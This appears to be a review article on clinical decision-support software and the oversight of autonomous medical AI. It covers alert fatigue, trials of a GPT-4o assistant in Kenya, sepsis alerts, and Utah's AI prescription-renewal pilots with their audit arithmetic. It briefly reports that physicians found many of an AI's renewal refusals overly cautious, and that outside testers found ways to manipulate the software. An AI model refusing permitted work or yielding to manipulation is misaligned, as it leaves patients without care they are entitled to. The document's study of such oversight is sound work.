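If most alerts are irrelevant, hospitals could try using software to show only the useful ones. Poly and colleagues trained five machine learning models on 6,453 prescriptions that had triggered alerts about mismatches between a drug and the patient's diagnosis at a teaching hospital in Taiwan. The best model, a neural network, had a sensitivity of 87% and a specificity of 83% in predicting whether the physician would accept an alert. Poly and colleagues propose hiding an alert, or making it passive, when the model predicts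 that the physician will reject it. Physicians would receive a weekly email about the alerts they hadn't seen.

Their reported figures imply that physicians accepted about 58% of the alerts, far more than the 4% to 10% in the studies they cite. For every 1,000 alerts, the filter would hide roughly 430, including about 75 that physicians would have accepted. A weekly email would come too late for many of those 75 patients.

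A bigger problem is that the model predicts what the physician will do, not whether the alert is right. Its inputs include the identity of the physician and the department. If one doctor dismisses every alert, including the correct ones, the filter will learn to stop showing them to her. Her patients would then have the least protection, although her override rate would look better. Training the filter on expert judgments of whether each alert was appropriate would be safer, but these judgments are expensive to collect. Poly and colleagues tested their models only on past prescriptions, so it is unknown how physicians would respond to the remaining alerts.

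### Interrupting only for serious concerns

Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi, tried a different way to limit interruptions. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who have three years of training and a year's internship. At first, these clinicians had to press a button to get feedback from a language model, which they did in only about 60% of visits. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes the next version, AI Consult, which checks every visit in the background.

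Whenever the clinician finishes an important field, such as the diagnosis or the medications, the software sends the notes to GPT-4o and displays one of three results. A green tick means no concerns. A yellow bell is a passive notice of a moderate concern, which the clinician can open or ignore. A red pop-up is an interruptive alert for a serious concern, which the clinician must acknowledge but can then leave the decision unchanged.

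Penda had to do a lot of work to get the timing and thresholds right. It first considered running the check when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then the clinician had often explained the plan and didn't want to take it back. Early versions raised too many red alerts about missing details in the patient's history. Acknowledging one alert could also trigger another before the clinician had finished typing. Without the green tick, clinicians waited in case a warning was still coming.

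Korom and colleagues studied 39,849 visits after Penda randomly gave half of its clinicians access to the tool. The software also ran silently for the other half, so the researchers could see which alerts those clinicians would have received. At first, 35% to 40% of visits in both groups ended with a red concern unresolved. The pop-ups made hardly any difference, partly because the system was slow and didn't display them reliably. Penda fixed these problems, coached the clinicians and showed them how they ranked among their colleagues. The share of visits with an unresolved red concern then fell to 20% in the AI group and stayed at about 40% in the other.

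Independent physicians who reviewed a sample of the notes found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the AI group after this change. In the first month, the reductions had been 6% and 4%, and either could have been due to chance. It isn't clear how much of the later gain came from the coaching and how much from the repairs. Visits also took longer with the tool, at a median of 16.4 minutes compared with 13.0. OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, paid for the study and helped analyse it.

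### The 2026 trial in Kenya

Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) then ran a randomised trial at 16 Penda clinics, reported in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. Most of the team were outside researchers, but three members had co-written the earlier study. They assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult and followed 9,691 patients for 14 days. They added no incentives to use the tool.

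Six Kenyan family physicians judged the outcomes and note quality. In 2,000 visits they reviewed, the odds of an appropriate diagnosis were 74% higher with the tool, and those of an appropriate treatment plan were 71% higher. The median consultation took 11 minutes in both groups, so the extra three minutes in the earlier study may not be typical. WEMU's *This AI tool promises a 'second sight of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) describes a clinician who thought a baby just had a cold. A yellow message prompted her to check his heart, and she heard signs of a defect that a specialist later confirmed.

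The main outcome was treatment failure, which included unresolved symptoms that brought the patient back, unplanned emergency care, a missed diagnosis and death. It occurred in 2.2% of patients with the tool and 2.0% without it. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds were 23% lower with the tool, but the confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. WEMU reports this as a 23% decrease in treatment failures, although the unadjusted rate was slightly higher with the tool. The adjustment matters because the mix of clinics differed between the two groups. One clinic supplied 23% of patients in the AI group and 9% in the control group.

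The trial therefore doesn't show that the tool prevents treatment failure, but it doesn't rule out a modest benefit. Agweyu and colleagues estimate that the true effect lies between 13 fewer failures and one more failure per 1,000 patients. They designed the trial to detect a halving of the failure rate, which was optimistic because most patients in primary care recover anyway. Bilal Mateen, one of the researchers, told WEMU that a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference. Part of the improvement in diagnoses and plans may be better note-taking, since the tool checks the same notes that the reviewers graded.

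The trial's panel reviewed 1,000 red (serious) alerts and considered the advice mostly or definitely safe and appropriate in 92%. Clinicians followed it fully in 20% of cases, partly in 57% and not at all in 23%. The panel considered their decisions to follow or not follow the advice justified in only 28% of cases. So false alarms did not justify most of the clinicians' resistance at Penda.

### Why clinicians ignore some advice and follow other advice too readily

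Clinicians ignore alerts, yet in the evidence on automation bias they accepted wrong suggestions too often. Both can happen because the advice differs in how often it is right, when it arrives and how much work it takes to follow.

A clinician who has dismissed many false drug alerts has good reason to expect the next one to be false. In the mammography experiment with deliberately wrong scores, the first ten suggestions were all correct, so the radiologists learned to expect correct suggestions. In both situations, people apply what they have learned about the tool in general to a case where it doesn't hold.

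The timing of advice also matters. Participants in an experiment usually get advice on a question while they are trying to answer it. A drug alert appears after the doctor has chosen the drug, when she may be thinking about the next patient. The Penda clinicians who had already explained a treatment plan were in a similar position.

These systems also differ in which response is easiest. A radiologist can accept a suggested category without extra work, but disagreeing means trusting her own reading over the software's. A doctor can dismiss a drug alert with one click but has to find another drug to follow it. The neurologists could also choose a suicide assessment with one click, but carrying it out meant raising a difficult subject in a visit about something else. If people tend to save effort, they will accept too many suggestions and dismiss too many alerts.

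The same doctor can make both kinds of mistake with the same tool. She might dismiss nine out of ten interaction alerts and still assume that a prescription is safe when no alert appears. At Penda, the physicians who reviewed the notes found a treatment error in 68% of visits where the final result for treatment was red and in 34% of visits where it was green. A clinician who took the green result as approval would have had no reason to look for the errors in those visits. The reviewers often disagreed with one another, so the exact figures are uncertain.

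## What makes clinicians keep using a tool that asks for effort?

Adoption means continued use, but researchers often measure earlier signs, such as what kind of tool clinicians say they would like or how many respond in the first months. A clinician can ask for an unobtrusive tool and then forget it's there, or complain about a form but keep filling it in because it helps.

### What clinicians say they want

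Jones, Banks and colleagues (2022), in *Barriers to and Facilitators for Acceptance of Comprehensive Clinical Decision Support*, interviewed 22 physicians, nurses and other clinicians who treat injured patients in a group of 12 hospitals in the American Midwest. The participants first watched a six-minute video about a prototype that guides the care of patients with broken ribs. Seventeen of the 22 wanted such a tool to start automatically, with the recommended orders already ticked. For example, it might fill in a painkiller dose that suits the patient's kidney function. But 8 of the 11 physicians also said that the tool had to let them use their own judgment about individual patients.

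A tool that prepares orders and lets the physician change them before signing fits both wishes. But pre-ticked orders carry a risk that the participants didn't face in the interviews. In the experiment with pre-filled notes, people overlooked more of what the software had left out.

The counts are minimums, because Jones and colleagues counted only people who raised a topic unprompted. The team then redesigned the prototype, removing all six hard stops from its admission orders. It also planned to stop notifying clinicians who already follow the recommended practice often enough, and to resume if they no longer do.

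For *Desired Characteristics of a Clinical Decision Support System for Early Sepsis Recognition*, Silvestri, Kmiec and colleagues (2022) interviewed 15 clinicians at the University of Pennsylvania's hospitals about a hypothetical sepsis alert. The clinicians wanted it to be unobtrusive, such as a flag in the patient's summary, and to point to a clear next step. They disliked alerts they had to acknowledge before continuing.

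One nurse seemed more bothered by repetition than by the request itself. She was content to acknowledge an advisory once and give a reason if it then went away for a while. People may also approve of a tool for their colleagues without using it themselves. Several participants thought the alert would be most useful to someone else. An internal medicine clinician suggested surgeons, who treat fewer infections, and some nurses suggested the clinicians who prescribe antibiotics.

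All 15 participants had less than ten years of hospital experience, and neither study observed anyone using a finished tool. The interviews are good evidence of what annoys clinicians but weaker evidence of what they will use. In the suicide-screening trial, when clinicians received the kind of passive notice these participants preferred, they chose to assess the patient in only 4% of visits.

### Typing in what the record already holds

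*The Impact of Information Relevancy and Interactivity on Intensivists’ Trust* tested whether having to enter data changes how physicians respond to a prediction. The 47 participants, critical care physicians at five Israeli hospitals, each assessed three written cases with a simulated tool that predicts bacteremia, a bloodstream infection. The researchers randomly gave each physician one of three interfaces:

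| Interface | Values shown beside the charts | What the physician had to enter |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The ten that mattered most to the algorithm | Nothing |
| 2 | Those that clinicians normally use | Nothing |
| 3 | Those that clinicians normally use | The patient's current values |

Physicians with the third interface had to copy the values from the written case before they could see the charts or the prediction. Neither this step nor the choice of values shown changed how often physicians agreed with the prediction, but those who saw the algorithm's own ten values reported less trust in the tool than those who saw familiar ones.

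Physicians who rated the tool as more interactive also trusted it more. Both ratings came from the same questionnaire session, and someone who likes a tool may rate everything about it highly, so this doesn't show that typing creates trust. The interface that required typing did not raise trust, and more experienced physicians trusted it less. The finding about experience may be due to chance, because it was only just significant (p = 0.05) and the researchers tested several such statistical interactions. They suggest that some participants found the typing dull or redundant, which is plausible because the values were already in front of them.

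With 15 or 16 physicians in each group and three cases per physician, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference in agreement. All the predictions were accurate, so it also can't show whether entering the values helps physicians notice a wrong prediction. The researchers left out the fourth combination, in which physicians would type in the algorithm's preferred values, because it seemed unrealistic. The effect of typing is therefore known only for familiar values. Each physician used the tool in a single session, so the experiment can't show whether physicians would put up with typing every day.

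### A form that doctors began to complete

A tool for suspected pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the arteries of the lung, gives better evidence about effort in real work. *Improving Provider Adoption With Adaptive Clinical Decision Support Surveillance* (Khan, Richardson and colleagues, 2019) tracks its use in two emergency departments of Northwell Health, a New York hospital group. When a doctor ordered a test that might be for a clot, the tool opened a form with the Wells criteria, a standard list of risk factors. After the doctor filled in the form, the tool calculated the patient's risk and offered matching orders. It was meant to prevent unnecessary CT scans.

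Few doctors completed the form at first. In focus groups, they said it appeared when they weren't considering a pulmonary embolism and didn't let them order a CT scan for patients at intermediate risk. In December 2015 the team stopped ordinary chest CT orders from triggering the tool and allowed the scan for patients at intermediate risk. It also added a preliminary question about whether the doctor was considering a pulmonary embolism. The table compares the months before these changes with the five months after.

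| Emergency department | Visits that triggered the tool | Forms completed in an average month | Completion rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, before | 6.7% | 23 of 360 | 6.5% |
| First, after | 5.2% | 82 of 280 | 29.3% |
| Second, before | 6.4% | 47 of 319 | 14.7% |
| Second, after | 5.1% | 111 of 263 | 42.6% |

Showing the form less often explains only a small part of the increase. If doctors had completed the same number of forms as before, the completion rates would have risen to about 8% and 18%. Instead, the number of completed forms more than tripled in one department and more than doubled in the other.

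The form didn't get shorter either, and doctors now had to answer an additional question before it. But after the change, a doctor who wanted a scan for a patient at intermediate risk would get the order by completing the form. Previously she wouldn't, so she had good reason to dismiss it. The change also made her less likely to see the form while investigating something else.

Khan and colleagues had no control group and made the changes together, so they can't tell which one mattered most or rule out other causes. They report that the higher rates lasted well beyond the five months, but doctors still left more than half of the forms incomplete in both departments. The researchers didn't report whether the tool reduced unnecessary scans. Allowing more scans may have made the tool easier to accept but less effective for its original purpose.

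Clinicians can also reject a tool that works. Khan and colleagues describe an earlier Wells tool at another hospital. After the hospital introduced the tool, the share of CT scans that found a clot rose from 9% to 12%, but emergency physicians resisted it so strongly that the hospital eventually removed it.

### A sepsis alert that asks for an answer

TREWS, the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System, is a sepsis tool from Johns Hopkins that calls for effort from clinicians without interrupting them. It calculates the risk of sepsis from data already in the record and places an icon in the clinician's patient list. Clicking the icon opens a page that shows why the alert appeared and which treatments the patient has had. The page prompts the clinician to confirm that the patient has sepsis, dismiss the alert, or pause it until she knows more, but she can carry on working without answering.

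*Evaluating Adoption, Impact, and Factors Driving Adoption for TREWS* (Henry, Adams and colleagues, 2021) reports on the use of TREWS at five hospitals over periods of 11 months to two years. Clinicians evaluated 89% of the 31,591 alerts, 73% of them within three hours. In earlier studies of decision support, clinicians typically responded to between 6% and 45% of alerts.

Clinicians were rarely asked to evaluate an alert, which probably helped. The 1,965 clinicians who used the page evaluated alerts for 28,243 hospital visits, or about 14 visits each over the whole study. By comparison, Khan and colleagues cite a study in which clinicians received an average of 56 alerts of all kinds a day. Even with TREWS, clinicians were less likely to answer promptly when their unit had received many alerts in the previous 24 hours.

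Clinicians who had recently evaluated another alert were 22% more likely to answer within three hours. Perhaps they learned from using the tool that it was worth the effort, or perhaps clinicians who like new software were more likely to answer both alerts. The study can't separate these explanations. Emergency department staff were also more likely to answer, possibly because they saw more of the alerts and spent more time in the record.

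The answers suggest that clinicians were judging the alerts and that the high response rate did not come from careless clicking. They confirmed 38% of the alerts they evaluated. Henry and colleagues later identified sepsis cases from the records, which allows a rough check. By that standard, clinicians confirmed 71% of the evaluated alerts for patients with sepsis and dismissed about 75% of the false ones. In the review formula, d was about 75% and f was 29%.

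Clinicians dismissed alerts for roughly 2,200 patients with sepsis, which is an uncomfortably high number. Some of these patients may not have had clear symptoms yet, and experts disagree about how to identify sepsis from records. Clinicians also dismissed correct alerts more often in the evening and at night. Henry and colleagues suggest that busy clinicians may have found it quicker to dismiss an alert than to evaluate the patient and complete the paperwork. If so, asking for effort can affect how accurately clinicians respond as well as how often.

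Patients with sepsis received antibiotics earlier, by 1.85 hours at the median, when a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours than when clinicians dismissed it or did not answer in time. Much of this difference may not be due to the tool, because a clinician who confirms sepsis already believes the patient needs treatment.

The hospitals also worked hard to get clinicians to use TREWS. Before the launch, a team explained the tool and recruited supporters among the clinicians, and weekly emails then tracked how each unit responded. The 89% reflects this support as well as the tool's design. Johns Hopkins, Katharine Henry and the senior researcher, Suchi Saria, are entitled to income from Bayesian Health, the company that sells the technology.

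### Why TREWS users kept answering

In *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption*, Henry, Kornfield and colleagues (2022) report interviews from one of the five hospitals that help to explain the response. The 13 physicians and 7 nurses interviewed had used the tool for at least six months. They all preferred it to the hospital's previous sepsis pop-up, which kept reappearing for patients whose diagnosis was already clear.

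Few clinicians understood how the algorithm worked, and some thought it just checked whether readings had passed fixed limits. They were still willing to use it, and had learned to trust it by watching how it behaved with different patients, and from colleagues, department heads and studies of its accuracy. The bacteremia simulation also suggests that trust doesn't depend on understanding the algorithm, since showing physicians its preferred values made them trust it less.

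Clinicians could also quickly check an alert. After early feedback from staff, the developers made the software wait for a sign of organ dysfunction before alerting them. A physician could then look for symptoms at the bedside. The delay gives up some of the early warning that makes prediction attractive, but clinicians may not respond to an alert they cannot verify.

Besides aiding diagnosis, the tool helped emergency staff decide whom to see next and helped teams coordinate treatment. Physicians felt that the decision remained theirs, although several worried that others would rely on the software and stop assessing patients properly. Henry and colleagues interviewed only people who had used the tool for months and were willing to talk about it, so the study does not include clinicians who had given up on it.

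Another sepsis tool, the Epic Sepsis Model, fared much worse than TREWS. Staff at one major health system acknowledged only 13% of its alerts in 2023, according to the commentary *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*. The model reportedly identified high-risk patients in 87% of cases overall, but in only 53% when it used data from before anyone had ordered a blood culture. Many of its correct warnings may therefore have come after clinicians already suspected sepsis. The commentary credits much of TREWS's greater success to the nurses and intensive care physicians who helped design it, but notes that the two tools also differ in their data, their definition of sepsis and the support they received.

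Hospitals continue to buy the commercial version. Cleveland Clinic (2025) announced a wider rollout after pilots at two of its hospitals, and MedCity News (2026) also lists the University of Rochester and MemorialCare among the customers. Management decides whether to buy the tool, but clinicians at each hospital still have to decide whether an alert warrants a response.

### A score that faded from use

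In November 2017, Duke University Hospital introduced a tool that required almost no effort to use. Software from the records company Epic calculated each patient's risk of an unplanned return to hospital and displayed it in the record as a score from 0 to 100, coloured red, yellow or green. Staff were supposed to give patients with a red score a more careful discharge plan and closer follow-up.

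For *Learning From the Adoption of a Readmission Clinical Decision Support Tool*, Sperber, Haas and colleagues (2026) held three workshops with case managers, therapists and resident physicians to find out why use of the readmission score had declined. Some staff still looked at the score, but many didn't know it existed. Trained staff had left, the COVID-19 pandemic had taken over people's attention, and the hospital had begun to press for shorter stays. Residents who had never learned about the score couldn't teach it to the next group.

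The tool had some lasting benefit even as its use faded. Case managers said the red colour had prompted them to ask certain patients more questions, until those questions became part of their normal assessment. One said, "now we know what we're looking for." Counting how often they looked at the score would not measure this effect.

Sperber and colleagues used the workshops to draw a diagram of two kinds of feedback. The first starts with outside pressure from Medicare, the American public insurer for older people, which cuts payments to hospitals with too many readmissions. The threat makes managers interested in the score, so they train staff to use it. If that works, readmissions fall, the penalty shrinks, and managers lose interest, so the loop limits itself.

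The second kind can sustain itself because staff use the score more when they see that it helps their patients. At Duke this feedback was weak because readmissions happen after patients have gone home, often under the care of a different team, so a clinician who prevents one doesn't see the benefit.

### What the simulation adds

Sperber and colleagues turned the diagram into a mathematical model. In simplified form, its central equation is

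share of discharges with a readmission avoided = U × R × E,

where U is the likelihood that staff use a red score, R is the share of discharges with a red score, and E is how often using it prevents a readmission. U is itself the share of staff with training multiplied by how often they pay attention to the score.

Suppose, with invented figures, that half of the staff have training and look at the score for 40% of discharges, so U is 20%. If 15% of patients have a red score and acting on it prevents a readmission one time in five, the hospital avoids

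0.20 × 0.15 × 0.20 = 0.6% of discharges returning,

or 18 patients in 3,000 discharges. A clinician who handles 50 discharges a month would have about one fewer readmission every three months, and she couldn't tell which patient it was. A TREWS user, by contrast, could examine the patient the same day.

The team ran the model under three sets of assumptions. In the first, training was quick, few staff left, and attention to a red score always prevented a readmission. Readmissions fell rapidly, but interest faded as the rate approached Medicare's target. In the second, competing priorities were stronger, so the hospital trained fewer people and readmissions fell less. In the third, those priorities remained, but success was much easier to notice. Staff stayed interested after management lost interest, and readmissions fell below the target.

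These runs show that the loops in the diagram could produce the pattern that staff described, but not that they caused it at Duke. The researchers chose the inputs to explore the model's logic and have not yet calibrated the model against real data from Duke or anywhere else. A different diagram might produce the same decline.

The third run also relies on the assumption that staff will perceive success at 3.5 avoided readmissions a month rather than 100. Duke discharges more than 100 patients a day, so 3.5 a month is about one discharge in 850, and no clinician would notice that unaided. The hospital would have to show staff the results, for example on a dashboard, which Sperber and colleagues suggest but didn't test. A dashboard would also need a fair comparison group, because readmissions can fall for other reasons.

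### Is low intrusiveness enough?

Being unobtrusive is not enough to keep a tool in use. Duke's score interrupted nobody and required no input, yet it faded from use. TREWS didn't interrupt clinicians either, but it prompted them for an evaluation each time, and they nearly always gave one. The embolism form interrupted doctors while they were ordering tests, and its use rose when it appeared for more relevant patients and led to an order the doctors wanted.

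Clinicians seem willing to make an effort when a request is rare, concerns a decision they are already making, and leads to something they can see or use. Copying values that the computer already has meets at most the second of these conditions. Unobtrusive design still matters, because pointless interruptions make clinicians less willing to respond to useful requests.

This explanation comes from comparing different tools in different hospitals, and TREWS had far more continuing support than Duke's score. A better test would randomly assign wards to the same sepsis alert with or without the request for an evaluation, follow them for at least a year, and measure treatment as well as responses. Response rates alone would make the version that asks for an answer look better, because a clinician can read a passive score and change her plan without leaving any record that she used it.

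## Who notices errors when no clinician reviews each case?

When a tool acts without a clinician's approval, the patient may be the first person able to notice a mistake. Hospitals and regulators therefore have to oversee the tool as a whole. They can restrict what it may do, make it withhold doubtful results, audit samples of its work, track what happens to patients and keep the power to switch it off.

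### Limits set in advance

UpDoc, an app that gives insulin instructions to adults with type 2 diabetes, relies mainly on limits. According to the clearance documents from the FDA (2025), a clinician enters the type of insulin, the starting and maximum doses, the blood sugar target and the rule for adjusting the dose. The patient then reports blood sugar, meals and symptoms by typing or talking, and the app applies the rule. By default, a single adjustment can't exceed 20%.

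Even when each dose increase is capped, the total increase can still grow large. If the rule allowed an increase every three days, five increases of 20% would take a patient from 20 units to about 50 in roughly two weeks. The maximum dose prevents this, so a clinician who sets it carelessly removes much of the protection.

UpDoc also withholds instructions if a patient reports a symptom that the plan doesn't cover. The app locks and tells the patient to seek medical attention. It can lower a dose daily, but repeated decreases trigger clinician review.

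Patients can talk to the app freely, but a fixed formula calculates the dose. FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* requires the company to keep the dosing logic deterministic in any later change it makes under a pre-agreed plan, so the same inputs must always produce the same dose. This makes the software easier to test, but it doesn't protect against wrong inputs. If a patient misreports a reading, the app will apply the formula correctly and still get the wrong dose, and the limits only restrict how far off that dose can be.

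The company did no clinical testing for the clearance. It tested the software, its security and whether people could use it safely. The FDA judged the app substantially equivalent to an older insulin calculator. The clearance therefore gives no estimate of how often the instructions harm patients.

### Why missed disease is slow to surface

Autonomous retinal software makes a diagnosis instead of following a clinician's plan. The FDA authorised the first such system, IDx-DR, in 2018. Staff at an ordinary clinic photograph the patient's retinas, and the software recommends either referral to an eye specialist or another test in 12 months, or gives no result if the photographs are too poor. In the trial that supported the authorisation, which Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues published in 2018, the software had a sensitivity of 87% and a specificity of 91%.

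The quality check catches blurred photographs, but not clear ones that the software misreads. If 100 of 1,000 patients have disease that needs a referral, the software refers 87 of them, and the other 13 are told to come back in a year. About 819 healthy patients get the same advice, so roughly one in 64 of the patients given that advice has the disease.

Nobody has an immediate reason to look for those 13 patients, because their records show only a normal result and retinopathy often causes no symptoms until it is advanced. If one of them tests positive a year later, the clinic can't easily tell whether the disease is new or the software missed it the first time. Others will have moved away or gone to another doctor. If a clinician had reviewed these cases and disagreed with the software, the records would contain a trace of the error.

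In mammography, too, missed cancers can go unnoticed when radiologists don't read every exam. AITIC found 11 cancers among the 19,917 exams that would have gone unread, but only because radiologists also read every exam in the usual way. A random audit of 1,000 of those exams would more likely than not have found no cancers.

Large faults are easier to notice. If a new camera made the software pass nearly everyone, the share of patients it refers would fall sharply. A clinic that tracked this share could notice the drop within days, without knowing anyone's true diagnosis. Tracking would not reveal a small, steady number of missed cases, because the share would stay the same.

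### How many cases an audit needs

Suppose an auditor checks n randomly chosen cases and finds no errors. If the true error rate is p, the chance of this is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance at 5% gives the highest error rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean audit:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n.

If an auditor reviews 100 cases and finds no errors, the true error rate could still be 3%. Ruling out a rate above 1 in 1,000 with 95% confidence takes about 3,000 cases without an error, or 100 hours of work at two minutes per case. One error in a sample of n cases raises the upper limit on the error rate from about 3/n to about 4.7/n, so the auditor would then need about 4,700 cases to reach the same conclusion.

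The formula assumes that the auditor recognises every error. If the auditor catches only a share d of them, the audit can show only that the error rate is below 3/(n × d). If d is 50%, the audit needs 6,000 cases instead of 3,000 to establish the same limit. Auditors who see the software's answer first are susceptible to the same automation bias as other reviewers.

To estimate how much disease retinal software misses, an auditor should draw the 3,000 cases from patients the software did not refer. If the sample comes from all patients, many of the cases will be referrals, which a specialist will examine anyway.

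### Prescription renewals in Utah

Utah began testing autonomous prescription renewal in January 2026, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. Doctronic's software asks patients about their condition and renews prescriptions for about 190 drugs, including some for high blood pressure, diabetes and depression. It is not allowed to prescribe new drugs, change treatments or renew controlled substances.

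The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) sets out three phases of oversight for software that renews prescriptions. In the first, a physician approves each renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. In the second, a clinician reviews each renewal soon after the software issues it, and in the third, clinicians check only a random sample. In every phase, the software must pass complex or contradictory cases to a physician, and patients and pharmacists can ask for a physician.

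Utah's AI prescription renewal programme was still in its first phase after seven months, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. It was therefore semiautomated, or A2 on Liu and Liu's gradient, and would reach A3 only in the second phase. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*, however, describes the programme as working without physician involvement.

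Accounts differ on how many cases physicians must review before the software acts alone. Becker's reports the first 250 prescriptions in each drug class, while *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) reports the first 250 patients. If 250 prescriptions in one class contained no errors, the error rate for that class would be below about 1.2%, but 250 patients spread over 190 drugs would average little more than one patient per drug.

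The second phase is unclear too. Healthesystems reports that clinicians will review every decision for the next 1,000 patients, while Fierce Healthcare reports that they will review a 10% sample. If each patient had one renewal and reviewers found no errors, they could put the error rate below 0.24% under the first account and below about 0.9% under the second.

The results of the first five months, as reported by Fierce Healthcare, work out like this for every 1,000 requests:

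| Software's decision | Requests | Physician's view |
|---|---|---|
| Renew | 720 | Agreed on about 655, wanted more information on about 65 |
| Don't renew, pass to a physician | 280 | Agreed on about 193, considered about 87 overly cautious |

A second physician then reviewed the cases in which the first had wanted more information. In 97% of cases, at least one of the two considered the renewal appropriate. This figure is biased in the software's favor, because the second physician reviewed only disagreements and so could only raise the agreement rate. No second review is reported for the renewals the first physician had approved, some of which may have been wrong. Doctronic's own physicians did these reviews, although the state has started an independent one.

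The physicians also judged each renewal on the information the software had gathered, so they could easily miss something it had failed to ask about. The American College of Physicians (ACP) objects to renewals without a physician's review at the time, partly because a refill request can be a chance to notice that a patient is getting worse. An audit of the software's records would probably undercount these missed chances.

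*Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's update after about three months, reports no serious safety incidents. Doctronic had rated the risk from its disagreements with physicians as none to minor-to-moderate. Outside testers who tried to manipulate the software found potential vulnerabilities, which the state thinks are unlikely to harm typical users. There was not yet robust evidence of benefit. The pilot can't save much physician time while physicians approve every renewal, so its effect on workload will be visible only after that safeguard ends.

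### Shrinking review

Utah announced three more pilots in October 2026. In one, August AI will also renew existing prescriptions, and in another, Expect Fitness will plan pelvic floor therapy. According to Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026), licensed prescribers will at first check August AI's renewals before patients receive them, but in later phases they will check them only afterwards.

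The third company, Nolla Health, does more than renew prescriptions. According to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026), its software scans a patient's face, scores the acne, chooses among eight creams and gels, and sends the prescription to a pharmacy. A physician reviews the first 100 patients' prescriptions before they are sent, and reviews the next 400 patients' prescriptions afterwards, once a week. After that, a physician checks at least 10% once a month.

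If all 500 patients' prescriptions were correct, the error rate would be below about 0.6%. That may be good enough for acne creams, whose most likely side effects are redness, dryness and peeling. The monthly checks would add evidence slowly. If the software wrote 1,000 prescriptions a month, checking 10% of them would take 30 months to cover 3,000 cases, but the pilot lasts 12 months unless the state renews it. If 1 in 1,000 prescriptions were wrong, the software would make about ten errors every ten months, and the physician would see about one of them.

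The acceptable delay before review depends on the treatment. A physician who finds after a week that a patient was prescribed the wrong acne cream can still tell the patient to stop using it, but a week is far too long to leave a wrong insulin dose uncorrected.

Nolla's arrangement is more independent than Doctronic's because a physician chosen by the state's medical licensing board will oversee the reviews. The new pilots also have outside evaluators (Stevens, 2026, *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*).

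### Who can stop the tool

In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the licensing board asked Utah to suspend the Doctronic pilot immediately. The state refused, saying that a physician was reviewing every renewal. That was a reasonable answer in the first phase, but physicians won't review every renewal in the third. The board can advise the state but can't stop the software.

The state can notice errors through the reports that Doctronic must submit under the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026). The agreement lets the state end the arrangement at any time and for any reason, and it requires Doctronic to report each month how many requests the software accepted and refused and how often physicians agreed. Doctronic must also report any harm from a renewal "of which Participant becomes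 aware". But a patient who feels ill on a renewed drug may well go to a family doctor or an emergency department, and neither has an obvious reason to tell Doctronic.

A rule for suspending a tool has to balance false alarms against delay. Suppose a regulator stops a tool when an audit of 1,000 cases finds at least two serious errors. This rule will stop a tool with a true error rate of 5 in 1,000 96% of the time, but it will also stop one with a rate of 1 in 1,000 about a quarter of the time. *Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI*, a 2026 review of reviews, lists open questions for researchers, including which measures should trigger action and how to audit a tool when the true diagnosis arrives late or seldom. The review's questions for hospitals are meant only as illustrations.

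Average accuracy alone is a poor trigger for action. *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* warns that a system can stay accurate overall while getting worse in one hospital or patient group. If nine of ten equally sized clinics have an error rate of 1% and the other has 6%, the average is only 1.5%. Performance can also change when the software hasn't, which *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* attributes to shifts in patients, clinical practice, equipment and how staff code records.

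Deliberate changes to the software also weaken the earlier evidence. Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company could tune the software to approve more renewals, since physicians had considered many of its refusals overly cautious. The tuned version would then approve cases that the old version had passed to physicians, which are probably riskier than average. An auditor should start a new count of error-free cases for this group.

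### Scopes of practice and safety cases

Liu and Liu's "automation scope of practice" would gather a system's limits in one place. They pair it with an "autonomy safety case", which links the system's authority to evidence from the place where it operates and to the remaining risks. If the conditions for that authority are not met, the hospital withholds the action, moves the system to a lower level or suspends it.

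For UpDoc, a scope of practice might list the allowed insulins, the maximum dose and the symptoms that lock the app. A safety case would be an argument that this particular clinic's patients are safe within those limits, backed by evidence such as audits of their doses and blood sugar. The FDA clearance would be part of that argument, but because it wasn't based on clinical testing, the clinic would have to supply much of the evidence itself.

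*Enhancing Physician Resilience to Generative AI* gives examples of how an institution might assign tasks to tiers. Software may schedule follow-ups within set rules, with audits afterwards. Treatment selection is in the tier of tasks that nobody may delegate. That would rule out Nolla's acne pilot if taken literally, but the examples are meant to be adapted locally, and acne cream carries much less risk than chemotherapy. An institution would also have to move a task to a stricter tier when a patient becomes unstable or data are missing.

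A related proposal, *Recoverability-Centered Trajectory Governance for Long-Horizon Clinical AI Agents*, focuses on changes in the individual patient. Its "trajectory safety case" is used to assess whether delegation is still justified for that patient, even if the software hasn't changed. For example, someone who develops kidney failure while using an insulin app may need less insulin because the body clears it more slowly, so a plan that was safe when the clinician wrote it could become dangerous.

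None of these proposals has evidence that it prevents harm. Liu and Liu call for independent evaluation of whether their scheme is feasible, how much work it creates and how it affects care. It could create considerable work, since someone has to write a safety case for each use and keep it up to date. *Enhancing Physician Resilience* isn't independent support for the scheme, because Liu and Liu wrote it with one other person.

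### What hospitals report doing

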